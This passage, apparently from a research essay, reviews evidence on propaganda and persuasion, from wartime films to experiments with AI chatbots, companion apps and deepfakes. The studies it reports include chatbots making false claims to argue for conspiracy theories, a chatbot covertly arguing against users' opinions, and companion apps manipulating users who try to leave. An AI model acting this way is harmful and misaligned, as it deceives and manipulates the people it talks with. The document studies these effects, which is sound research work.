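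The average conceals some differences. According to *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015), statistics have more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories have more influence on what people intend to do. In *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020) pooled 61 papers and found that anecdotes are more persuasive than statistics when people are emotionally engaged, for instance because a threat is severe or concerns their own health, and less persuasive when engagement is low. In *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, Choi, Chen and Guo (2025) find that stories in environmental messages increase the sense of risk and the intention to act, and that video strengthens the effect on the sense of risk.

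These results give the emotional theory some support on the effect that matters most for propaganda, which is moving frightened people to act. But the studies compared different forms of evidence and did not compare true claims with false ones.

Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 127 papers in *Appealing to Fear* (2015) and found that frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. The average recipient was therefore more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group. The messages worked better when they also included advice on what to do about the danger. Most of them were about health, where the danger is usually real, so the estimate is weak evidence about fear of an imaginary enemy.

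Political advertisements seem to move supporters more than opponents. *Emotional Campaigning in Politics* found that videos made viewers angrier or more deeply moved when the videos came from the party they preferred. Viewers who felt these emotions were more willing to vote, donate and recommend the party, but the advertisements did much less to win over opponents. Benz similarly concluded that *Der ewige Jude* mainly strengthened the views of committed Nazis.

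### Video against text

Jason argued that film persuades because people tend to believe what they see. Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues tested this with more than 7,600 Americans in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (2021). Some watched a political video, some read a transcript of it and others got neither. The first experiment used political advertisements and the second used popular clips about Covid-19.

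People who watched the video were more likely to believe that the events in it had really happened, so Jason was right about belief. But video had only a small advantage over the transcript in changing attitudes and intended behaviour. A viewer can believe that a politician made a speech and still disagree with it.

The gap between belief and persuasion would probably be smaller when the whole dispute is about whether something happened. Anyone who believed the Soviet date for the Katyn massacre, for example, had to blame the Germans. For the same reason, a fabricated video of a crime might matter more than a fabricated video of someone making an argument.

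Other evidence also suggests that moving pictures have no general advantage. When Hovland's team taught map reading, soldiers who saw a film scored 46.6 per cent on a test, those who saw still pictures with a lecture scored 48.2 per cent, and those who saw neither scored 39.5 per cent. *Examining the Persuasive Effects of Health Communication in Short Videos* cites earlier findings that video has smaller effects than text, perhaps because readers have to imagine the scene. In one experiment it reviews, a story had more effect than plain information on how threatening people found influenza, but not on what they intended to do.

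The main thing video adds to a message may be a person to look at. In *More than scientists*, a 2025 study of climate-change videos, the messenger's characteristics explained over 21 per cent of the variation in how motivated each viewer felt. Older, attractive men filmed in natural settings motivated viewers most. Several features of the wording, including the length of the message, together explained about 3 per cent. But the study used existing videos whose speakers differed in many ways at once, so the figures do not show what would happen if a different person read the same script.

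### How far the experiments reach

Most of these experiments measure the effect of a single viewing, while the Nazi and Soviet states repeated their themes for years. The army showed some men two of Capra's films, two days apart, and they were no more motivated than those who had seen one. This is some evidence that the effect doesn't build up quickly, but we can infer little from it about repetition throughout childhood, which Voigtländer and Voth studied.

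The topics are also mild. People seldom have much at stake in an argument about vitamin C, and no researcher could ethically test whether a film makes people more willing to kill their neighbours. The Crystal Lake experiment came closest to testing hate propaganda, and it found one of the largest effects. Ang's historical study of the same film suggests that the effects could go beyond attitudes.

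Participants also lived in free societies, which probably makes the effects smaller than they would be under a dictatorship. Some features of an experiment increase the effects, because participants watch to the end, have few distractions and often answer questions immediately. The delay before testing was two weeks or less in Gillig and Greenwald's experiments and nine weeks in the army's longest test, so Peterson and Thurstone's 19 months remains unusual.

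None of these film experiments varied emotion and accuracy separately. Doing so with the railway-crossing film would take four versions: an emotional one about a real death, an equally emotional one about an invented death, and a plain version of each. If truth matters little, the two emotional versions should persuade equally well, even after viewers have had a chance to check whether the death was real. The experiment would still show only how those particular films worked. Hovland and his colleagues recognized this problem when the War Department asked them which medium was best. They answered that a researcher needs a sizable sample of films for the same reason that a researcher needs a sizable sample of viewers.

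## Experiments on facts and accuracy in AI conversation

Chatbots make it much easier to test a large sample of messages, as Hovland's team had wanted to do with films. The large language model behind a chatbot writes new messages for every participant, so researchers can randomly vary its instructions and then check thousands of its claims.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular position, and then rated their agreement again. Participants could stop after two exchanges but went on for seven on average, which took about nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive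 conversation.

A persuasion effect of 10 points here means that people agreed 10 points more strongly on average than the control group, not that one person in ten changed sides.

The 707 statements included left-wing and right-wing positions on subjects from housing to national security. The 19 models ranged from one small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, two of the most advanced available in spring 2025. Larger models were only modestly more persuasive. Models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive.

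Training a model specifically to persuade could achieve more. The researchers used about 56,000 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict which reply would change someone's opinion most. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked one. This made openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive on average. It raised the persuasive effect of a small version of Meta's Llama from about 6 points to about 9, matching a far larger version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Personal information about the participant added less than half a point, although many people expect it to be AI's great advantage.

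### Facts against stories and moral appeals

The researchers also gave the models one of eight instructions, chosen at random for each conversation. The simplest was to be as persuasive as possible. The *information* instruction was to present plenty of facts and evidence, and the *storytelling* instruction was to use personal experiences and compelling narratives. *Moral reframing* meant tying the model's position to the listener's own moral values, and *deep canvassing* meant drawing out the listener's views before arguing. The other three instructions were to appeal to what most people think, to imitate parliamentary debate, and to choose freely among all the methods.

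The information instruction worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction. No other strategy, including storytelling, beat the plain instruction by more than 1.4 points, and two of them, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did significantly worse.

Facts were more persuasive than stories when a language model supplied both in text, whereas stories and statistics performed about equally in the film and health experiments. But this is a weak test of emotional mobilisation, because a chatbot has no personal experiences to share and a typed anecdote lacks the actors and music of a film like *Zoya*.

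To find out what made some conversations more persuasive, the researchers had GPT-4o extract all 466,769 fact-checkable claims from the models' messages. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), and the researchers counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers did the same for 198 messages. Their results correlated closely with the model's, at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for their accuracy. But all 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o, and other models made more false claims than it did.

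Strategies with a higher claim density were more persuasive, with an average correlation of 0.76. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information instruction and fewer than ten under the other instructions.

### More persuasive and less accurate

Across all the conversations, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate. But several of the changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. With the information instruction, 62 per cent of the claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under the other instructions. With the same instruction, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in another. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was also 3.5 points more persuasive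 than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

If the model makes 25 claims and 62 per cent are accurate, the listener hears about 15 true claims and nearly ten false ones. If it makes ten claims and 78 per cent are accurate, about eight are true and two are false. By this rough calculation, the more persuasive conversation, with 25 claims, contains roughly twice as many true claims and more than four times as many false ones.

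A model can become more persuasive without becoming less accurate. When the researchers gave models of different sizes the same training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training models to imitate earlier successful conversations raised their accuracy by almost 5 percentage points and left their persuasiveness about the same. Accuracy fell mainly when developers or researchers pushed a model to make dense arguments. A model that has to produce 25 facts may run out of ones it can state reliably and add guesses, though the experiments did not test this.

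The false claims probably weren't what made these conversations more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it became no more persuasive. This is weak evidence, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A comparison across all the conditions is more informative, and it showed that a higher number of inaccurate claims was not associated with greater persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. This suggests that false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

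The researchers also picked out the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, given the model, its training and its instructions. These moved people by 15.9 points on average, and moved those who had disagreed at first by 26.5 points. They contained about 22 claims each, of which 30 per cent were inaccurate. The average conversation contained fewer than six claims, of which 16 per cent were inaccurate.

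### Debaters, canvassers and a slower AI

An instruction that persuades more than the plain one may still not have a large effect by human standards. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, therefore compared six leading models, all using the information instruction, with people who were good at persuasion. Participants typed with a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI.

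The human persuaders included 132 ordinary crowd workers. The researchers also held a persuasion tournament for 1,154 people and invited roughly the best tenth to compete. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, and paid them to research those issues for about eight hours. They also hired 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best performers in each expert group could win up to £1,000.

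| Human persuaders | Their persuasion effect (points) | The AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI's lead over the coached debaters is estimated from that experiment alone. Its lead before coaching, measured the same way, was 6.0 points, so coaching narrowed the gap, although the debaters' improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

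Limiting the AI's speed and length worked much better. The debaters had taken about a minute and a half to write each reply of about 54 words, while the AI had produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, its persuasion effect dropped by 4.2 points, and it tied with the coached debaters.

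The researchers then compared 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI. Claim density accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the groups' average persuasion effects (R² = 0.89). They measured density on a logarithmic scale, so an increase from 5 claims to 10 corresponds to the same gain in persuasion as an increase from 10 to 20. When they counted only accurate claims, the figure dropped to 75 per cent.

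Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. How strongly they felt that a partner had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. They felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

### Does the number of claims cause the persuasion?

Hackenburg and his colleagues think that AI wins mainly because it can deliver more information. Their experiments make this plausible but don't prove it, because they never assigned the number of claims at random. They assigned models, instructions and speed limits, each of which changes several things at once. An instruction to use more facts may also make messages longer, more specific and more confident. Slowing the AI also reduced the number of words and claims it produced. With the slower AI, participants found the arguments weaker and thought they had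 learned less. They also felt less understood and enjoyed the conversation less, but those ratings fell only about half as far.

The R² of 0.89 was also calculated from 13 averages, so claim density could explain nearly all the differences between groups of persuaders but little of the difference between one listener and the next. Similarly, average age predicts average height almost perfectly across 13 school classes, but it is hard to guess from birthdays which child in a class is tallest. Even for group averages, the estimate can be very uncertain. The margin of error around the 2025 correlation of 0.76 ran from 0.05 to 0.99.

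One 2026 result fits the explanation badly. After coaching, the debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a rise of 54 per cent, to an implied total of between four and five. The slowed AI made about 12 claims but did no better than the debaters. If only the number of claims mattered, the AI should have won clearly. The debaters may have chosen better claims, or done something else well that the count doesn't capture.

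Listeners may also take many specific facts as a sign of the speaker's expertise or effort, without weighing the facts themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that their data can't rule this out. Being told who wrote a message seems to matter little. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which policy messages shifted opinions by almost 10 points whether the label named an AI or a human expert, and most participants believed the label. But a label is different from an impression of expertise that comes from the message itself. Testing the effect of that impression would require messages with just as many facts, impressive but irrelevant, and none of these experiments used them.

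Another experiment, covered in PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026), held the facts and arguments constant and changed how the AI presented them. In one version, the AI asked reflective questions to help people persuade themselves. Participants moved roughly 2.5 to 4 points on average, and the style of presentation made less difference than established theories of persuasion predict. This is some evidence that the facts and arguments themselves persuaded people.

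### Taking the facts away

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested more directly whether facts matter by removing them from conversations about conspiracy theories. In 2024 they had shown that a chatbot could reduce people's belief in such theories for at least two months. For the new research, they recruited Americans who each described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. GPT-4 then argued against the theory, and the participants rated their confidence again.

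The first of two experiments had 1,290 participants and changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard: reasons and evidence against the theory | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not to persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to be brief | 13.8 |
| Participants told to expect a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
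| AI told to use no evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version did clearly worse than the standard one. The other differences could be due to chance, although the experiment was too small to detect gaps smaller than about 6 points.

In the conversations without evidence, the AI still said that the theory was false, but it used analogies, stories and appeals to feelings. It asked people who suspected a plot behind the attacks of 11 September 2001 to think of the victims and the first responders. These conversations averaged less than one specific factual claim, compared with about 13 in the others. The researchers analysed the messages and found that people changed their minds more when the AI used more evidence and cited more sources. Rapport, storytelling and appeals to empathy made no clear difference.

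Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to directly comparing facts with appeals to feeling, and facts were much more persuasive. It has two weaknesses as a test of the wider claim. First, the instruction removed reasoning along with the facts, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. Second, a conspiracy theory is largely a belief about what happened. Someone who thinks the moon landing was faked because the flag seemed to wave can learn that a rod held it out, but there is no equivalent fact for a recruit who doesn't want to fight.

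Facts also seem to matter in elections. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts* describes American trials in which a six-minute conversation with an AI moved support for a presidential candidate by nearly four points out of 100. The same research team ran experiments during the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. According to Costello and colleagues, the AI was far less persuasive there when it could not use factual claims.

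The brief version complicates the claim-density explanation. It used half as many words as the standard conversation and made about a third fewer claims (18 against 26), yet it was no less effective. Costello and his colleagues suspect that the right evidence matters more than the amount. Their second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, supports this. A single message written to answer the participant's own reasons reduced belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for an unrelated chat. A film can't answer each viewer's reasons in this way.

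Deference to AI is not the main explanation either. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but even those with low trust lowered their belief by about 11 points more than a comparison group. In a separate experiment the paper cites, people who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their beliefs about as much as those who knew they were talking to an AI.

### Arguing for the false side

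In these debunking conversations the AI was mostly arguing for the truth, so they can't show whether its facts had to be true to persuade people. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans for a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers then told the AI to argue either for or against it, and allowed it to lie. Their fact-checking classed 91 per cent of the theories as false.

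In an experiment with 814 participants, the ordinary version of GPT-4o lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by 12.9 points when it argued against the theory and raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for it. The difference in size between these effects is small enough to be chance. Of the checkable claims, 23 per cent of those for the theories were plainly false, compared with less than 5 per cent of those against them. Participants also said that the AI arguing for the conspiracy theory gave them more new information and better arguments, perhaps partly because it was agreeing with something they already half believed.

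In an earlier experiment with a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed, arguments for false theories were on average as persuasive as arguments against them. But large shifts were more common among people who heard the case against a theory. Of these, 16 per cent moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with 818 new participants and told the AI to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When the AI argued against the theories, it lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before. When it argued for them, it raised belief by 4.6 points, less than half the earlier effect. The number of checkable claims per conversation hardly changed, averaging 12.6 in the earlier experiment and 12.0 in this one, counting both sides together.

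So accuracy can matter a great deal even if listeners can't detect it. Only a limited number of true facts support a false theory, so an advocate who can't make up the evidence the argument needs soon has a weak case. The result also counts against the idea that only the number of claims matters, because a similar number had much less effect when the AI could no longer make up the best ones. The comparison is between two experiments, not randomly assigned groups, but the fall in effect was large and occurred on only one side.

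Once exposed, the AI's false claims lost their persuasive effect, as some of Goebbels's forecasts did. In the experiment with ordinary GPT-4o, the researchers told participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy that the AI had misled them. A second conversation then corrected the false claims. Belief in the conspiracy fell by 15.4 points and ended slightly lower than at the start. Cinemagoers who heard the invented crime statistics in *Der ewige Jude* in 1940 got no such correction.

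This evidence contradicts the first half of the claim about propaganda and supports part of the second. Dense factual argument can persuade strongly without much emotional appeal. But audiences respond to evidence that seems relevant and specific, and they have little ability to tell whether it is true. In the town voting on a railway barrier, the opponents' leaflet with its twenty made-up figures might have worked fairly well until somebody checked them.

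### Signing petitions and giving money

Propagandists usually want people to act as well as agree, and the evidence that facts help is weaker for action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AI models asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and give their names and email addresses. A conversation with the AI increased the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

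In the second experiment, the researchers compared eight strategies and found that the conversations that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Presenting facts about the issue was among the best strategies for increasing support for the petition but the worst for getting people to sign it, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how to act raised signing by 21.2 points, and a mixture of all the methods raised it by 23.7. An openly emotional strategy raised signing more than facts did, but less than planning or asking for small commitments first. These results give the emotional theory only modest support, since arousing feeling was not especially effective at getting people to act either.

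Opinions changed most among people who did not already support the cause, while signing increased most among those who did. The recruits who watched *Why We Fight* had similarly accepted much of its argument without becoming keener to fight. But signing a petition is far easier than fighting, which may be why the AI could get people to sign at all.

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured donations in their contest between AI and expert humans. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

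The researchers had told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation would achieve. This suggests that some facts, particularly those about what an action will accomplish, can move people to act. But every AI conversation used this strategy, so the experiment can't show that it worked better than an appeal to pity. Participants also rated the AI above the canvassers on every quality the researchers asked about, including how much it stirred their emotions.

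### Persuasion in everyday use

Participants in all these experiments were paid to have a conversation in which an AI argued with them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested conditions closer to ordinary life by giving 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

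Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The gap was smaller on the full attitude scale, where the open conversation had about ten times the effect of the covert argument (0.36 standard deviations compared with 0.034).

This result doesn't show that people are immune to hidden persuasion, because the two groups differed in how much argument they received as well as in whether it was open. A covert chatbot can make its argument only when the subject comes up, and most people probably don't discuss economic policy with a chatbot very often. The conspiracy experiments also found no clear difference when participants knew that the AI was meant to change their minds, so openness is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap. The amount of argument seems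 to matter more, with a few minutes of concentrated argument persuading people more than weeks of occasional remarks.

This fits *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), in which models were clearly persuasive when researchers told them to argue for one side but had no measurable effect when they gave information in their usual way.

The effects of a single conversation also fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people from their attitude experiments, in most cases about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A few months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. In the 2025 experiments, around 40 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, which suggests that most of the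 loss comes in the first few weeks.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla argue that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. The Nazi state came much closer to forcing people to watch its propaganda when it made its newsreel compulsory. A government or company that wanted similar exposure through a chatbot would have to make it raise politics unprompted, and users might then notice or go elsewhere, as German radio listeners could.

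## Emotional style, voice and generated video in AI systems

In most of the AI experiments so far, people typed messages to a stranger about a policy, a candidate or a conspiracy theory. Facts were persuasive in these conversations, but typed debate leaves out most of what film-makers used to stir their audiences, such as faces, voices and music. It also leaves out friendship, which a chatbot can imitate for months. AI systems might therefore persuade through feeling in ways that these experiments did not test.

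### Warmth and personality

A friendly manner is the simplest emotional tool a chatbot has. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tested whether it helps a chatbot persuade people, using 407 participants in the UK. Participants read about Harborview, an invented city that wants an automatic flood barrier. Experts had assessed the project's risks and recommended a budget to cover them, which would leave less money for other services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. An assistant built on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and participants answered both questions again.

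The assistant used the same arguments with everyone, and the researchers varied only the presentation. A warm version praised the participant's questions and added emojis. A tailored version explained its points with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies. Some participants got both warmth and tailoring, and some got neither.

The plain assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding either warmth or tailoring alone made it about 7 points less persuasive, but the version with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people judging a flood budget wanted competence, and that praise and personal references may have looked like attempts to win them over.

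The study gives better evidence that warmth and tailoring failed to help than that they did harm. Both negative effects were barely statistically significant, and neither remained significant after the researchers controlled for the length and readability of the answers. Compliments and emojis are also a weak form of emotional appeal, and participants had nothing at stake in Harborview.

Participants' decisions followed a different pattern from their confidence. Of those who had first approved the budget, between 54 and 60 per cent rejected it after the chat, whichever version of the assistant they had used. Only 9.5 per cent of those who had first rejected it then approved it.

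*The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger emotional contrasts. In the study, 360 people in the EU and the UK each talked for three minutes to one of eight chatbots, which asked for donations to an invented wildlife charity. Each chatbot was either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The emotional ones told personal stories of grief or joy, while the rational ones cited statistics. The researchers told all eight chatbots to make up realistic details. Participants then chose how much of a virtual €10 to give.

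Donations did not differ significantly among the eight personalities, and the emotional chatbots raised about as much as the rational ones. The pessimistic chatbots, which dwelt on loss and death and never mentioned hope, tended to raise slightly more, though the result was borderline. They also put people in a worse mood and seemed less trustworthy and less competent to them. If the extra giving was real, it resembles the German public's generous response to Goebbels's appeal for winter clothes, which also came from a source that had lost credibility.

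The study did not fully separate emotional appeals from rational ones. When the researchers asked a separate group to identify the chatbots' styles, fewer than half recognised the pessimistic rational ones as rational, perhaps because statistics about dying animals are themselves upsetting. Every participant also heard an appeal from a chatbot, so the study can't show whether any of the eight chatbots increased giving.

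### Companion chatbots

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer friendship or romance with a chatbot. Their makers earn money from subscriptions, paid extras or advertising, which gives them a reason to keep people talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested what happens when a user tries to leave by having GPT-4o pose as a user on six apps, chat briefly and say goodbye, 200 times on each.

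In five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of the replies were emotionally manipulative by the researchers' criteria. The share ranged from 13.5 per cent in Chai to 59 per cent in PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was making users feel they were leaving too soon, followed by suggesting that leaving would hurt the chatbot. The sixth app, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, so companion chatbots don't have to behave this way.

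De Freitas and his colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then send a farewell message. Jessie answered with an ordinary goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Average extra time (seconds) | Average extra messages |
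|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |
| Role-played grab of the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| Plea not to leave, because Jessie needs the user | 42 | 0.9 |

All five tactics kept people longer. The hint, which relied on curiosity, was the most effective, and the plea for sympathy was the least. Participants' ratings of their own feelings suggest that curiosity and anger drove the extra conversation, rather than guilt or enjoyment. Some people stayed only to object or to be polite. One person answered the plea with "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". In a sample of those who wrote back, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving.

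This is a short-lived effect on behaviour. The team did not ask whether people who stayed an extra minute came to believe anything new, and another of its experiments found that the tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app. Success in keeping people online also does not predict success in changing their minds. In the first petition experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, effects on opinions and on signing were almost uncorrelated (0.05).

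Guilt and political argument may both work better on someone who has confided in the same AI companion for months. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the persuaders in their contest between AI and human experts were all strangers to the participants, and that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) offers some evidence from longer use, based on a trial in which people talked to ChatGPT every day for four weeks. Emotional support from the AI shifted people's preferences for such support even when they had not chosen it. This finding concerns where people want to turn for comfort, and it leaves open whether they would also accept the chatbot's arguments about immigration.

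### Spoken conversation

The same trial randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) cites what appears to be this trial as finding that the choice between text and voice had no significant effect on loneliness or on how much people socialised with others. It concludes that researchers should test separately whether a more human-sounding voice changes people's feelings or behaviour, rather than assume it does.

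Voice seems to change what people talk about. *Future You* (2025) compared text, voice and avatar versions of a chatbot that played the user's future self. In the text version, just over half of the conversation was about careers, business and advice. With a voice or an animated face, people talked more about their families and about life in general. Those subjects might help a persuader arouse feeling, but the comparison didn't test persuasion.

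A speaking chatbot would also lose the speed and length that the AI's lead over champion debaters depended on. Nobody can listen to 300 words as fast as an AI can type them, so if a spoken AI were as persuasive as a typed one, something other than the quantity of information would have to explain it.

### Generated video

Film's nearest counterpart in AI is generated video, especially the *deepfake*, a video or recording that AI has created or altered so that someone appears to say or do something they never did. The review *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* describes an abundant literature speculating about the harm deepfakes could cause. Many experiments test only whether people can detect them. Detection is a poor measure of influence, because a viewer may recognise a fake and still think worse of the person in it, or may be fooled and not care.

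*Let's Get Reel* (2026) measured both emotion and policy preferences. It presented the same kind of foreign-policy scenario as an AI-generated video, a long text with AI-generated pictures, a long plain text, or a short text. The video's effects on emotion and preferences were indistinguishable from those of the long plain text and marginally weaker than those of the text with pictures, although the researchers had expected video to have the strongest effects. All three long versions had larger effects than the short text. Earlier experiments had also found only a small advantage for human-made political video over transcripts. A more skilful video might have done better, just as *Jud Süß* outdid *Die Rothschilds*.

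The results are more mixed when a false story is about a person. A team in Ireland asked an undergraduate with no special training to make the most convincing political deepfakes he could. According to Hedrih (2025), in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, the team then showed 443 people damaging false stories about two Irish politicians as text, audio or video. Six per cent of those who read a story falsely remembered the event, compared with 14 per cent of those who got audio or video and 25 per cent of those who got a better-quality fake from a paid service.

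False memories did not reliably change voting intentions. The paid-service deepfake about one politician, Simon Harris, reduced people's willingness to vote for him by 23 per cent, and the audio version reduced it by 31 per cent. None of the deepfakes about the other, Mary Lou McDonald, affected voting intentions. Overall, the deepfakes were not consistently more damaging than the same lie in plain text.

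A larger experiment found that a deepfake can damage a politician's reputation even when viewers don't believe it. The communication researcher Michael Hameleers and his colleagues tested more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands, according to Petrova's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026). American participants watched either a genuine speech or a deepfake in which the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the people who stormed the Capitol. In the Dutch version, a moderate Christian Democrat appeared to give an extremist speech against immigrants.

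Viewers found the deepfakes much less believable than the genuine speeches, yet their opinion of both politicians fell. It fell most among the politicians' own supporters, who had more goodwill to lose. A fact-check made people even less likely to believe the video but did not restore the politician's reputation. This is some of the better evidence that a video can change how people feel about someone even when they don't believe it. But the effect was narrow. The videos didn't change viewers' positions on policy, and most of the damage had faded within a week. The data were collected in 2021, when deepfakes were cruder. A better fake might convince more people that the speech was real, but these results don't show how much further the politician's rating would fall.

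### Labelled and unlabelled fakes

In the main experiment of *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026), participants watched a deepfake of what looked like a secret recording of John Carter, a fictional local official, admitting he took a bribe. Without a warning, 86.5 per cent thought he was guilty and cited the video as a reason. A general warning that deepfakes exist reduced this to 62.5 per cent, and a specific warning that this video was a deepfake reduced it to 47.1 per cent. When background noise hid the confession, the figure was 10.4 per cent.

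The specific warning therefore removed about half of the video's influence. The result was similar in another experiment, which used a vegan influencer's fake confession to eating meat, where the figure fell from 87.5 to 56 per cent. Disbelief in the warning can't fully explain the remaining influence, because about half of the people who accepted that the confession was fake still relied on it.

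A weakness of these experiments is that Carter is fictional. Some participants may have called him guilty the way viewers of a crime drama call a character guilty, knowing that an actor is playing him. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out, but Hameleers's results for real politicians suggest that playing along with a story isn't the whole explanation. The groups in the main experiment were also small, at 34 to 48 people each.

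Adding to a deepfake warning may not help much. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, a deepfake witness accused someone of a crime, and the warning worked no better when viewers were also given reasons to doubt the witness.

Labels on written arguments do even less, as *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found for policy messages. This difference makes sense because a policy argument can be sound whoever wrote it, while a video of a confession is worthless as evidence if the person never confessed. Warnings that teach people about AI may work better than labels alone. Across two experiments with 3,208 people, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that such warnings cut the AI's persuasive effect by about 48 per cent.

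Labels can also make people doubt real videos. Some of Clark and Lewandowsky's participants saw a real recording of the actor playing Carter with a false warning that it was a deepfake. The share who found him guilty because of the video fell from 89.7 to 65.8 per cent. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes research by the foundation of an American association of political consultants, in which AI disclaimers on a mixture of real and fake videos made voters significantly more distrustful of the videos. A politician caught on camera could exploit this by calling the recording a fake. Misplaced suspicion can do serious harm, as it did when the BBC refused Alexander Werth's report from Majdanek.

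### Generated video in recent campaigns

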